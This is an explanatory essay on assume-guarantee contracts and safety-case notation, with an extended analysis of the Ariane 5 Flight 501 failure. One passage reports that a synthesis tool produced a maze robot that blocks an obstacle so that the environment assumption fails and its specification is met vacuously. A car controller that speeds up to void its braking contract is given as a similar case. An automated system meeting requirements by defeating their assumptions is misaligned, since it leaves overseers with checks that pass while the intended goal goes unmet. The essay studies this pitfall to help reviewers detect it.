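Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy found the missing ingredient in 1981, which is time. They required each component to keep its guarantee for one step longer than its environment has kept the assumption. In detail, the guarantee must hold at the start, and if the assumption has held up to step *n*, the guarantee must hold up to step *n* + 1. Two components that rely on each other are then safe by induction:

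1. Both guarantees hold at the start.
2. If both have held up to step *n*, then each component's assumption has held up to step *n*.
3. Each component must therefore keep its guarantee up to step *n* + 1.

Abadi and Lamport turned this into a theorem that covers any number of components and includes liveness guarantees. Their theorem allows circular reliance, but each component's assumption must follow from the safety parts of the outside assumption and the components' guarantees. A guarantee that something will eventually happen can support a conclusion about the whole system, but it cannot discharge another component's assumption.

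Applying the theorem can uncover a missing premise. When Abadi and Lamport tried to show that two queues joined end to end behave as one longer queue, the obvious statement was false in their notation. The contracts allowed two parties to change their outputs in the same step, which could violate a queue's assumption and leave that queue free to do anything next. They had to add an assumption that such simultaneous changes never happen. For a physical system, that assumption would need evidence.

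Liveness needs a different remedy. Filippidis and Murray (2015), in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, describe Alice and Bob, who each promise to act some time after seeing the other act. If neither ever acts, both have kept their promises. If Bob must also act once unprompted, Alice has to respond, then Bob again, and so on. They also describe a more general method, due to Amir Pnueli, that proves liveness guarantees in stages, each using only what earlier stages have established. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), on computer networks, writes the time explicitly into each assumption, which removes the need to choose a fixed order for the components.

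A deadline also works, because a program misses it at a definite instant. Suppose each copying program must have produced a 1 by step 5, assuming that the other does too. At step 4 neither has violated its guarantee, so under Misra and Chandy's rule each must have produced a 1 by step 5, whatever the other has done. The copying programs no longer meet their contracts, so a verifier would reject them.

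Engineers can also avoid circular reasoning. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, verify systems as chains of contracts. In their small example, a manager tells several databases either to commit a change or to abort it, and no two databases may end up disagreeing. The databases' contract assumes that the manager orders a commit only when all of them are ready, and never orders both a commit and an abort. The manager's contract guarantees this and assumes nothing. For each contract, they look for an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step as long as the assumption holds, and implies the guarantee. Together, these invariants form an invariant of the whole system. With some human help, the method also handled an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB that was beyond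 existing automatic techniques.

Dardik and Kang leave circular composition to future work. It would need care because their definition of a contract lets a component rely on its assumption at the same step for which it has to prove its guarantee. This causes no problem in a chain, but in a circle of two components, both guarantees could fail at the same step without violating either contract.

Similar circular arguments can appear in safety cases when two teams rely on each other's claims. Suppose the sensor team argues that the sensor's error stays within 1 m because the controller never brakes sharply enough to tilt the sensor. The controller team argues that the controller never brakes that sharply because the sensor's error stays within 1 m. These two arguments are just as consistent with a car whose sharp braking causes false readings, which in turn cause sharp braking. To repair this,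 the teams need evidence that both claims hold when the car sets off. They also need to show that the readings at any moment depend only on earlier braking, and the braking only on earlier readings.

No such evidence will help if the claims are about something that must eventually happen. Suppose one team claims that the car will release control once the driver takes the wheel, and another claims that the driver will take the wheel once the car releases control. Both claims can be true even if the car never releases control and the driver never takes the wheel. Someone has to be responsible for acting first, or for acting by a deadline.

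### Components that break their own assumptions

The braking contract also assumed that the car travels at 15 m/s. If the program controls the accelerator as well as the brakes, it can perversely meet the contract by speeding up to 20 m/s whenever it detects an obstacle. The assumption is then false, so the contract no longer requires any clearance. A consistency check doesn't detect this problem, because a car can travel at 15 m/s.

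No programmer would deliberately write a controller that meets its specification by making the environment assumption false, but a *reactive synthesis* tool might generate one. Such a tool takes a temporal specification and generates a controller that satisfies it against every possible behaviour of the environment. If the specification has the form "if *A*, then *G*", making *A* false is as good a solution as making *G* true.

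Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells. The robot must keep returning to two opposite corners, and its specification assumes that the obstacle will keep returning to the other two. Both have to pass through the same two cells in the middle, so the assumption implies that the obstacle will eventually leave the middle free. The robot could wait for it to pass and then move on, but the synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. Once the obstacle has gone through, the robot drives into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. If the obstacle is slow to set off, the robot parks in the middle. Either way, the obstacle can no longer keep visiting both its corners, so the assumption fails and the robot meets its specification without having to keep visiting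 its own. Majumdar and colleagues report that tools such as slugs regularly produce solutions like this.

The car's contract can be repaired by moving the speed limit from the assumption to the guarantee, since the program controls the speed. That doesn't work in the maze, because the robot doesn't control the obstacle's movements, though it can prevent them. Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a requirement called *non-conflictingness*, which means that at every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to meet its liveness assumptions. The requirement covers every run because the robot might leave the passage free in one run and block it in others.

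This requirement cannot be another clause of the guarantee, because a guarantee is a set of runs and non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. A robot that would let the obstacle pass and a robot that would block it can produce the same run if the obstacle never moves. The synthesis algorithm has to change instead. Majumdar and colleagues give one whose running time scales no worse with problem size than the standard method's, and in the maze it finds the sensible strategy.

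Some researchers have tried to force both *A* and *G* to hold, relaxing this requirement where it is impossible to meet. Others have assumed that the environment pursues its own goals competently. Majumdar and colleagues assume less about the environment, only that it will satisfy its liveness assumptions if the system does not prevent it from doing so.

A safety case still has to justify the claim that an assumption depends only on the environment. The emergency-braking supervisor of Narter and colleagues guarantees that the car will repeatedly return to its moving mode, assuming that both hazard signals are repeatedly off at the same time. An earlier version assumed only that each signal would repeatedly go off, which was too weak because the signals could alternate so that one was always on and the car never moved. Even the stronger assumption depends partly on the car. Once the car has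 stopped within 10 m of an obstacle, the urgent signal stays on until the obstacle moves. The car does not block the obstacle, as the robot did in the earlier example, but if the obstacle is a parked lorry, the assumption may still fail. The number of such questions grows with the number of ways a component can affect its surroundings, which is very large for a general-purpose AI system.

### Checks for a reviewer

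Before giving a contract proof any weight in a safety case, a reviewer can ask for:

- **An ordinary run.** The developers should produce one concrete run, with the component in place, that satisfies every assumption and looks like normal use. A run that satisfies the assumptions only because the car never meets an obstacle doesn't count.
- **A guarantee that should fail.** If the same assumptions also prove 200 m of clearance, they contradict each other.
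- **A component that should fail.** A controller that never brakes must violate the contract. If it doesn't, the guarantee is empty or the assumption is impossible.
- **A map of who relies on whom.** For every circle, the developers should name the safety properties involved, the evidence that they hold at the start, and the delay that makes the induction work. For every "eventually" in a circle, they should name the component that acts first or the deadline.
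- **A list of assumptions that the component can influence.** For each one, the developers should either move the condition into the guarantee or show that the environment can still satisfy it from every state the component can bring about.

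## Which unstated assumption destroyed Ariane 5 Flight 501, and would a contract have caught it?

A contract can pass every check on a reviewer's list and still fail when engineers move the component to a new environment. The best-known case is the first flight of Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units ran software that had worked on the previous model, Ariane 4. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to one conversion between two number formats.

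### From the conversion to the explosion

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units. Each measured the launcher's movements with gyros and accelerometers, and its computer turned the measurements into angles and velocities. The main on-board computer used these to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active and the other ran alongside as a backup. The units had identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

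Before launch, each unit aligns itself by finding the directions of gravity and north. The calculation assumes that the launcher is standing still at a known place. On Ariane 4, the designers let this function run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that controllers could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

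The alignment function calculates a number called BH, for horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program converts BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. In the sequence below, H0 is the command to ignite the main engine:

- **H0 − 3 s:** The units enter flight mode. The alignment function will run until H0 + 47 s.
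- **About H0 + 7 s:** The launcher lifts off.
- **H0 + 36.7 s:** In the backup unit, BH exceeds the 16-bit range. The conversion raises an exception, which signals that an operation has failed, and the unit's processor shuts down.
- **About 0.05 s later:** The active unit shuts down for the same reason. The main computer cannot switch to the backup, which has already stopped.
- **Immediately afterwards:** The active unit transmits a diagnostic bit pattern, and the main computer interprets it as flight data. To correct a deviation that never happened, it swivels the nozzles of the two boosters, and then of the main engine, as far as they go.
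- **H0 + 39 s:** The launcher is now flying at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow. Aerodynamic forces pull the boosters away from the main stage, which triggers the self-destruct system at an altitude of about 4 km.

BH grew so large because Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. The alignment function, which served no purpose after lift-off, would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later. The Board had unusually good evidence because searchers recovered both units near the launch pad, investigators read out their memories, and a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

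### Why the conversion had no protection

The developers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might cause a failed conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH. Protection uses processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer. The developers had reasoned that the three variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

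That conclusion was true for BH on Ariane 4. The Board confirmed that BH could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, and that the margin was adequate. But it also found that when the developers made the decision, nobody had analysed or fully understood which values BH could take after lift-off. It found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. The project partners had even agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

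This omission affected the tests too. The supplier rigorously tested the unit against environmental factors, beyond the levels expected on Ariane 5, but never ran it through Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. That test could have been done on the ground, with simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable to imitate the launcher's rotation. The Board concluded that it would have exposed the failure.

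At a separate simulation facility, engineers ran many complete flights on the nominal Ariane 5 trajectory and on degraded versions of it. Much of the real equipment took part, but software models stood in for the two inertial units. The original plan had been to include the real ones. In 1992 the project dropped this idea for several reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from their own tests.
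- The facility's electronics could not generate test signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate failures only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but objected that a system test should also verify the system as a whole, and that previous use on Ariane 4 did not validate a unit for Ariane 5. The facility used the right trajectory but not the real unit, which the supplier tested without that trajectory.

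### The missing contract

Assuming that the program did not rescale BH first, the contract on the conversion could have been:

- **Assumption:** Whenever the alignment function runs, BH is between −32,768 and 32,767.
- **Guarantee:** The 16-bit result equals BH up to rounding, and the conversion raises no exception.

No part of the inertial unit could discharge this assumption, because BH depends on how the launcher moves. Following it upwards leads to a claim about the rocket:

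1. BH stays within the 16-bit range if the horizontal velocity stays below some limit *v*max. (The public inquiry report does not give this limit.)
2. The velocity therefore has to stay below *v*max for as long as the alignment function runs, which on Ariane 5 means until H0 + 47 s.
3. So the planned trajectory, with all the deviations that engineers allow for, must keep the launcher below *v*max for about the first 40 seconds after lift-off.

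The last of these is an environment claim that was true of Ariane 4 but not of Ariane 5. A large margin on Ariane 4 gave little protection on Ariane 5. If BH grows in proportion to horizontal velocity and Ariane 4 never used more than a third of the available range, a rocket that gains horizontal velocity five times as fast would still exceed the range before the function stops.

In contract terms, reuse keeps the component *M* and its assumption *A* but changes the environment. The old argument required every behaviour of Ariane 4 to lie in *A*, and many years of flights supported that. The new argument required the same of Ariane 5. Refinement doesn't help here because the contract has not changed. A proof that the conversion meets its contract would still have been valid, like the braking proof on the wet road.

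Stopping the alignment function at lift-off would also have discharged the assumption. BH would never have had to represent the velocity of a rocket in flight, so the claim about the trajectory would have been unnecessary. The Board made this its first recommendation. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, reports in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the next two flights, 502 and 503, flew with the function disabled after lift-off.

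Even on Ariane 4, every launch violated the alignment function's assumption that the rocket is standing still. The results after lift-off were meaningless but harmless, because nobody needed them. Accurate alignment and continued operation of the unit are separate guarantees, and each should have had its own assumptions. It is acceptable for the alignment guarantee to stop holding when the rocket moves, but the guarantee that the unit keeps running should have covered every trajectory the launcher might fly.

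Other assumptions also failed. The unit's specification required the processor to stop after any exception, because the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Stopping one unit and using the other makes sense when a component breaks, but a design error affects both units in the same way because they are identical and receive nearly identical inputs. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) identified two implicit assumptions behind this design: that at most one unit would fail, and that a failed unit would fall silent. The second was violated when a failed unit sent diagnostic data. Correcting that alone would not have saved the flight, since the rocket had already lost its only two sources of guidance data.

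### Would a written precondition have helped?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that a contract would probably have caught the assumption that destroyed Flight 501. They blamed the way the project specified a reused module, not the managers, the programming language Ada, the designers or the testers. By their account, the requirement that the horizontal bias (BH) fit into 16 bits was in an obscure part of a mission document and nowhere in the code. In Meyer's language Eiffel, the conversion would have had a precondition that the horizontal bias not exceed a stated maximum.

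Jézéquel and Meyer gave three reasons for thinking that a stated precondition would have prevented the crash. Developers can turn on automatic precondition checks during testing, which might have caught the error. They can also leave the checks on in operation, although limits on processor time would probably have ruled that out. The argument rests mainly on the third reason: preconditions are part of a module's documentation, so any competent quality-assurance team would have checked every call against them and seen immediately that Ariane 5 did not satisfy this one.

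Part of this defence is too generous to the project. Jézéquel and Meyer write that the analysis was right for Ariane 4, and that engineers who have proved a condition impossible need not check for it. The conclusion was right for Ariane 4, but if nobody had worked out what values BH could take after lift-off, there was no proof to rely on. A proof of the assumption would have had to mention the Ariane 4 trajectory, and a reader might then have noticed that the rocket had changed.

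Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software for military aircraft, took issue with the "probably". Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, points out that the documentation could only have helped if all of the following had happened:

- The programmers wrote the correct precondition.
- The reviewers had the expertise to notice a violation.
- They read the code rather than some other document.
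- They gave this precondition enough attention among all the others.
- They had the necessary information about Ariane 5.

The last condition is the hardest to dispute. The partners had kept the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier's reviewers would not have had the data to calculate the range of BH. Checking the precondition during testing would not have helped either, because a supplier's tests with Ariane 4 data would never have violated it. In flight, the unit did detect the error, and an exception handler did what the specification required. Garlington notes that a further check would have needed a better response than shutting down, which is hard to design for a system that can neither stop nor turn to a human operator.

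The debate produced some evidence that people could write the precondition incorrectly. In the web version of their article, Jézéquel and Meyer gave the conversion an integer as input, although the real failure occurred when converting *to* an integer. As Garlington observes, the program would have failed before reaching the check. The magazine version has the right type, but in both versions the precondition has only an upper limit, so it would accept a large negative number that also doesn't fit into 16 bits. If two experts on contracts can leave out half the assumption after reading the accident report, a programmer could do so before the accident. An upper limit would have been enough for this flight if the overflow was positive, as the word "greater" in the Board's account suggests.

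Garlington's doubt that the developers would have written any precondition for BH, given that they considered an overflow improbable, is less convincing. BH was on their list of seven risky variables, and they had discussed why it needed no protection. They had agreed to rely on the condition "BH fits into 16 bits". Recording it would have taken one more line, though it would not have given them a correct reason to believe it.

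Garlington also assumes the rest of the project would have stayed the same, including the decision to omit the trajectory. Whether that is fair depends on what a contract obliges people to do. If a precondition is just a line in the code, people can leave it there without obtaining the data to evaluate it. But if nobody may integrate the unit until every assumption has been discharged, the supplier has to ask for the trajectory or pass the assumption on to the company that has it. Such a rule would have pushed the project to reconsider omitting the data. Jézéquel and Meyer relied on a diligent team to do the checking, and did not show that the Ariane project would have had such a rule.

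Jézéquel later retreated to a more defensible position, writing that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to avoid such a crash, but that a component's specification must be checked before the component is reused in a new context. The web page where he wrote this also collects comments by Robert Dewar and others. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, agreed that clear interfaces are valuable but found the claim for Eiffel unconvincing, because almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash.

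Garlington thinks an integrated test deserves the extra care. The error occurred on a normal flight with no earlier fault, so an ordinary test run would very likely have triggered it, and test staff could hardly have missed the complete shutdown that followed. This argument is strong for Flight 501 because the failure was easy to provoke. It is weaker for assumptions that fail only in rare combinations of circumstances, where a written assumption may be the only warning.

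### Whose job was it to know?

Le Lann disagreed with both sides about where the fault lay. The range of BH depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity, which is determined by physics and mission design. Le Lann argues that the programmers could not have been responsible for guessing it, and that somebody should have asked a flight engineer for the possible range on Ariane 5 before anyone chose a 16-bit format. To show that the fault was not in the software as such, Le Lann imagines the same conversion built as an electronic circuit with the same limited space for the result. The rocket would still have crashed, and investigators would have blamed the hardware.

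Le Lann goes further and claims that Flight 501 would have failed in the same way even if every module had been proved correct against the specification its developers had. This seems right, because the specification required the processor to stop after an exception and contained no trajectory that would have made the proof fail. A proof could have found the error only if it had covered the launcher and the unit together, with the Ariane 5 trajectory among its premises.

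Le Lann's later note is less persuasive. It argues that the failure had a single cause because everything else followed from nobody specifying that the alignment function should stop after lift-off. Only an engineer who knew Ariane 5 could have known the function was no longer needed. The omission comes early in the chain of events, which doesn't make it the only cause. Stopping the function would have prevented this crash, but so would protecting the conversion, and a processor that kept running after the exception might have too.

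The systems-engineering view also understates what the launcher's engineers needed from the programmers. The engineers knew the trajectory, but the 16-bit limit on BH came from how the unit was implemented and would not appear in any rocket's requirements. Wes Groleau, another contributor to the page with Dewar's comments, took the Board's findings to mean that after designing a component, its developers should document any restrictions that follow from the design, including restrictions nobody asked for. The integrator can then compare them with the new use.

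The Board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, which gives the supplier a chance to find the problem. It also recommended showing reviewers every restriction on the use of a piece of equipment, which gives the integrator the same chance. Either measure would probably have been enough to catch the problem on Flight 501 if somebody had then compared the trajectory with the equipment's restrictions.

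### Unwritten, out of sight or unchecked

The limit on BH was only partly unstated. The code did not state it as a condition, and the unit's specification listed no operational restrictions, but the partners had agreed on the assumption. The Board wrote that the volume of documentation had "essentially obscured" it from external review, though not deliberately. Garlington finds this wording ambiguous about how clearly any document stated it. A better candidate for the unstated assumption is that Ariane 5's trajectory would keep BH within range, since nobody seems to have examined that claim.

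"It was written where integrators did not look" is probably the better description of the limit on BH itself. A precondition in the code would have helped programmers who reused the conversion, but it might not have helped the launcher's engineers. In Garlington's experience, senior system architects often prefer English documents to source code. They would have been more likely to see the limit in the unit's specification, where the Board thought a declaration of limitations should be mandatory.

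The decisive omission was that nobody checked the assumption against Ariane 5. A test with the right trajectory would have exposed the problem even if no document had mentioned BH. Even a perfectly written assumption would have helped only if someone had compared it with the new rocket. Writing it down would have made that comparison more likely, because people would have known which quantity to compare. How much more likely is a guess, since the same partners had agreed to leave out the trajectory data.

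The Board also asked for outside reviewers who would judge the substance of arguments, rather than just check that verifications had been done. This matters for any safety case that reuses a component. A reviewer who asked only whether the developers had a reason for leaving BH unprotected would have learned that they had one, a large margin of safety. The reviewer would also have had to ask which rocket that margin applied to.

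## How does a safety case record what it assumes?

An outside reviewer would have struggled to find the Ariane partners' assumption about BH in the project's documents. A few years before the flight, researchers at the University of York had begun work on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram in which assumptions have their own symbol. GSN is now one of the two most popular notations for safety arguments. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), an English company, maintains its definition. The current version is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

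### Six elements and two arrows

| Element | Symbol | What the author writes in it | Example from the braking argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | rectangle | a claim | The car stops at least 2 m short of a stationary obstacle |
| Strategy | parallelogram | how some goals support a higher goal | Argument by the braking theorem |
| Solution | circle | a reference to an item of evidence | The checked proof |
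| Context | rounded box | information for interpreting a claim, or where to find it | The car approaches at 15 m/s |
| Assumption | oval marked A | a statement that the author does not support | The obstacle does not move |
| Justification | oval marked J | a reason for a choice | A proof covers every combination of values within the bounds, which road tests cannot |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A *supported by* arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to a lower goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An *in context of* arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

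An author who draws two goals under a third asserts that the lower two, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. GSN only records this assertion, and readers have to judge whether it is right.

### One sentence in three places

The main goal in the braking argument, G1, is that the car stops at least 2 m short. Under it is the strategy S1, "argument by the braking theorem", which leads to three more goals:

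- **G2:** If the sensor error, the brake delay and the deceleration are within their bounds, the car stops at least 2 m short. (Solution: the checked proof.)
- **G3:** The measured distance is wrong by at most 1 m. (Solution: the sensor test report.)
- **G4:** The brakes reach full force within 0.2 s. (Solution: the brake test report.)

The argument also needs the sentence "the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more", and the author has to choose a symbol for it.

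Suppose the author puts it in an assumption oval beside S1. The working group defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement" and says in its guidance that no further argument supports it, so the reviewer learns from the oval that nobody has argued for this sentence. The reviewer can ask whether the sentence is plausible, and may think of wet roads, but can't expect to find an answer in the diagram. Core GSN has no arrow from an assumption to a piece of evidence.

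If the author puts the same sentence in a context box, the reviewer is more likely to ask what G1 covers. According to the working group, a context element can be "a reference to contextual information, or a statement", and it defines or limits the scope of a claim. G1 then covers only stops in which the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more. If the car hits an obstacle on a wet road, G1 is still not false, because that stop was outside its scope, and nobody has claimed that the car will stay within that scope. The working group advises against this use of context. In its example, a context box contains "System X has no common mode failures", and the group recommends an assumption instead. A program that checks only the form of the diagram won't catch the mistake, because a context box may contain a full sentence.

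The remaining option is to record the assumption as a fourth goal, G5, under S1. A goal needs support, and an author who hasn't provided any should mark it with a hollow diamond, which means "undeveloped". Even a reviewer who knows nothing about brakes can spot a goal with neither a diamond nor anything beneath it, and so can software. Once the author attaches a test report, the reviewer can ask which roads and tyres the tests used, and whether 6 m/s² was a peak or lasted until the car stopped. The author could still attach a poor report, since GSN's rules call for evidence but don't ensure that it is good.

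SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* explains how to translate GSN into the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a common format for exchanging assurance cases between tools. Goals and assumptions both become claims and differ only in their labels. An ordinary goal is labelled "asserted", an undeveloped goal "needsSupport", and an assumption "assumed". A program can therefore list every claim marked "assumed" for a reviewer to go through.

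The translation handles context less well. A statement in a context box is supposed to become a claim labelled "axiomatic", as justifications do. The deceleration figure would therefore look more certain as context than as an assumption, even though it has no more evidence behind it. The translation code in the same document doesn't set that label or any similar one for context statements, so a search for "assumed" would miss the figure either way. If a context box refers to a document, the box becomes the same type of object as a solution, and only the link shows whether the author offered the document as evidence.

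### How far an assumption reaches

An assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument below that element, so the author doesn't have to repeat it there. Context works the same way, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

It therefore matters where the author attaches the deceleration figure. Suppose G1 has a second strategy for rain, in which the car drives at half the speed because it may brake less hard. If the author attaches "6 m/s² or more" to G1, the figure also applies to the rain branch, which is meant for cases where that assumption is false. Attaching it to S1 limits it to the branch that needs it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group requires that nothing below a goal contradict the goal's context. It doesn't state the same rule for assumptions, although a contradiction there could make an argument vacuous, as it can a contract.

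The scope of an assumption extends downwards, but the claims above it depend on it. If the engineers who tested the brakes assumed new brake pads, they might attach this assumption to a goal several levels below G4. G4 and G1 then depend on new pads, but a reader who looks only at the top of the diagram won't see that. Composing assume-guarantee contracts carries such assumptions up to the whole system's contract, but in a GSN diagram someone has to collect them from the lower levels, by hand or with a tool.

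### What a context box can hide

Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, examines an example from the first version of the GSN standard. The main goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and the attached context box contains only the words "Control System Definition". Graydon points out that the author could mean any of these:

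- The system that people operate matches this definition.
- This definition identifies the system that the argument is about.
- Readers can look up details of the system in this document.

If a box in a safety case is meant to state that the system matches its definition, it is a claim that somebody must check. If the box only identifies the system, it clarifies what the argument is about and can't be true or false. If it points to further reading, its effect on the argument is unclear, because a reader could look up anything in the document.

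The standard bans using context to support a claim, so a context box that defines the system should not be read as claiming that the system matches the definition. But Graydon found that a published method for writing safety arguments, by Hawkins and colleagues, depends on claims of this kind in context boxes. The method's example is an argument that an insulin pump is adequately safe because its makers have dealt with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. A context box lists the credible hazards. The argument fails if the list omits one, but the claim that the list is complete does not appear as a goal. On Graydon's analysis, a context box in this method contains two hidden claims, that the document it refers to is what its name suggests and that the document has every property needed by the argument below the box.

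This is dangerous when reviewers divide up a large safety case. In Graydon's hypothetical example, reviewer A reads the box as merely an explanation of the term "hazard list" and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B, who has a lower part of the argument, reads it as a claim that the list is complete and assumes that A has checked this, so nobody does. The example shows that the definitions allow this mistake, but not how often it happens. Something similar happened on Ariane 5, where the engineers simulating flights relied partly on the supplier's tests of the guidance units.

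Graydon proposes that authors use context only to explain terms, in the form "term: explanation". Readers should then judge the argument as if the explanation replaced the term wherever it occurs. In Graydon's version of the insulin-pump argument, a context box defines "identified credible hazards" as the hazards in the hazard log. Graydon adds the claim that the log contains all credible hazards as a new goal, which needs evidence.

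The same test works on the braking argument. Suppose G1 is the claim that the car stops 2 m short "on a dry road", and a context box defines a dry road as one on which the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more. After the substitution, G1 becomes the claim that the car stops 2 m short on roads where it decelerates at 6 m/s² or more. This is little more than the theorem, and it leaves open which real roads qualify. "Dry road" is also a bad name for this condition, since a dry road covered in leaves may be slippery. Graydon advises against terms whose everyday meaning could mislead readers.

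The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group has not adopted Graydon's restriction. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) instead describes a new symbol, the *assurance claim point*, a small square that refers readers to a separate argument for trusting a link or a document. The standard illustrates it with the same insulin pump. One square on the pump's design document leads to an argument that the document is free of errors and the right version. Another leads to an argument that the document still matches the pump, which a patient might have altered. This makes the hidden claims explicit, but only if authors use the extension. For the assumptions of a proof, Graydon's solution seems better, because it makes the missing premise an ordinary goal in the main argument.

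### Modules, and another kind of contract

A brake supplier may not want to show a carmaker its whole safety argument, and the carmaker may want to change suppliers without rewriting its own. GSN therefore allows authors to divide an argument into modules, with some extra elements:

- A *public goal* is one that other modules may refer to.
- An *away goal* repeats a public goal from another module and names that module, which contains the supporting argument.
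- An *away assumption* repeats an assumption from another module. Version 3 introduced it, mainly for use in contract modules.
- A *contract module* argues that goals in some modules support a goal in another, and that the contexts of all these goals are compatible.

A GSN contract records how two or more arguments fit together, whereas an assume-guarantee contract describes a single component. Its closest equivalent in GSN is a module's *interface*, which lists what the module offers to other modules and what it needs from them.

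Modular GSN borrowed from the theory of contracts. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, developed modular GSN for aircraft in which many functions share the same computers in changeable configurations, because writing a new safety case for every configuration would have been too expensive. Kelly compares a module's interface to Cliff Jones's rely and guarantee conditions. The goals that a module establishes are its guarantees. Goals that still need outside support, and references to other modules, are its rely conditions. The module's evidence and context must also stay consistent with those of every module it joins.

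In this scheme, Kelly counts GSN assumptions as context. If the controller module records "6 m/s² or more" as an assumption, the other modules only have to avoid contradicting it. A brake supplier's module that contains no claim about deceleration meets that condition, so the modules are compatible even though nobody has supported the figure. If the controller module instead lists the figure as a goal that needs support, the goal remains open until another module supports it. Supporting the goal this way is much closer to discharging an assumption in an assume-guarantee contract.

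Kelly admits that checking modules for consistency is hard because they describe their evidence and context in so many different ways. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives an example in which one module needs a property to hold seven days a week and another supports it only from Monday to Friday, so the two don't match, however good the weekday evidence is. Similarly, a sensor module that guarantees a 1 m error in clear air can't fully support a controller module meant for all weather. Software can find this mismatch between two formal contracts, but people have to notice it when the conditions are written in ordinary English.

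A module's interface must also include assumptions from deep inside its argument. Kelly wanted the interface to list all of a module's context, wherever it occurs in the argument, and gave Ariane 5 as an example of the harm hidden assumptions can cause. Under Version 3, the interface lists the relevant elements "in scope" for each public goal. Since scope extends downwards, someone applying this literally could leave out an assumption attached below that goal, such as the one about the new brake pads. Kelly's rule produces longer lists but seems safer.

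Two modules may support each other, provided that the combined argument contains no loop. If two components rely on each other, drawing two goals with arrows in both directions would create a loop, so the safety case has to set out the induction, with separate goals for the starting state and for each component's next step.

### Side-claims and defeaters

A GSN strategy describes an inference but makes no claim. The working group advises that an author should be able to delete every strategy without affecting the logic, so a diagram may contain no explanation of why the lower goals are enough to establish the upper one.

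In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want authors to attach *side-claims* to the steps of an argument, stating what else must be true for the subclaims to establish the main claim. In the insulin-pump argument, the subclaims would be that the makers have dealt with each listed hazard, and the side-claim would be that no credible hazard is missing from the list. For the car, the side-claim could be the braking theorem, with its proof as evidence, and the three bounds would then be ordinary subclaims. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) similarly bases confidence in a conclusion on the premises and on a justification of the inference.

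Bloomfield and Rushby think that every reasoning step should eventually be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the subclaims and side-claims are. While a case is incomplete, an author can add the side-claim "something missing here" and leave it without evidence as a reminder. The GSN working group instead regards safety arguments as generally inductive, meaning that their premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. It warns reviewers against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument".

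The two positions are closer than they seem, because Bloomfield and Rushby treat the step from evidence to a claim separately and ask only how well the evidence supports the claim. No number of braking tests can prove how a car will brake on every road. But an author can argue deductively from "the car reached 6 m/s² on the tested roads" to "it does so wherever people drive it" by adding the side-claim that the untested roads are no more slippery than the tested ones. This moves all the doubt into the side-claim, where a reviewer can see and dispute it, without reducing the overall doubt.

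Assurance 2.0 also requires developers to record *defeaters*, reasons to doubt part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the car reached only 4 m/s² on a wet road it is meant to use. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt a claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that every test car had new tyres.

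*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems, says that developers should then investigate each defeater. They can set it aside if they refute it, but they have to change the argument or the system if it stands. The case is complete only when they have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Without the option of accepting some doubts, nobody could finish a case about public roads, because people can always think of another exception.

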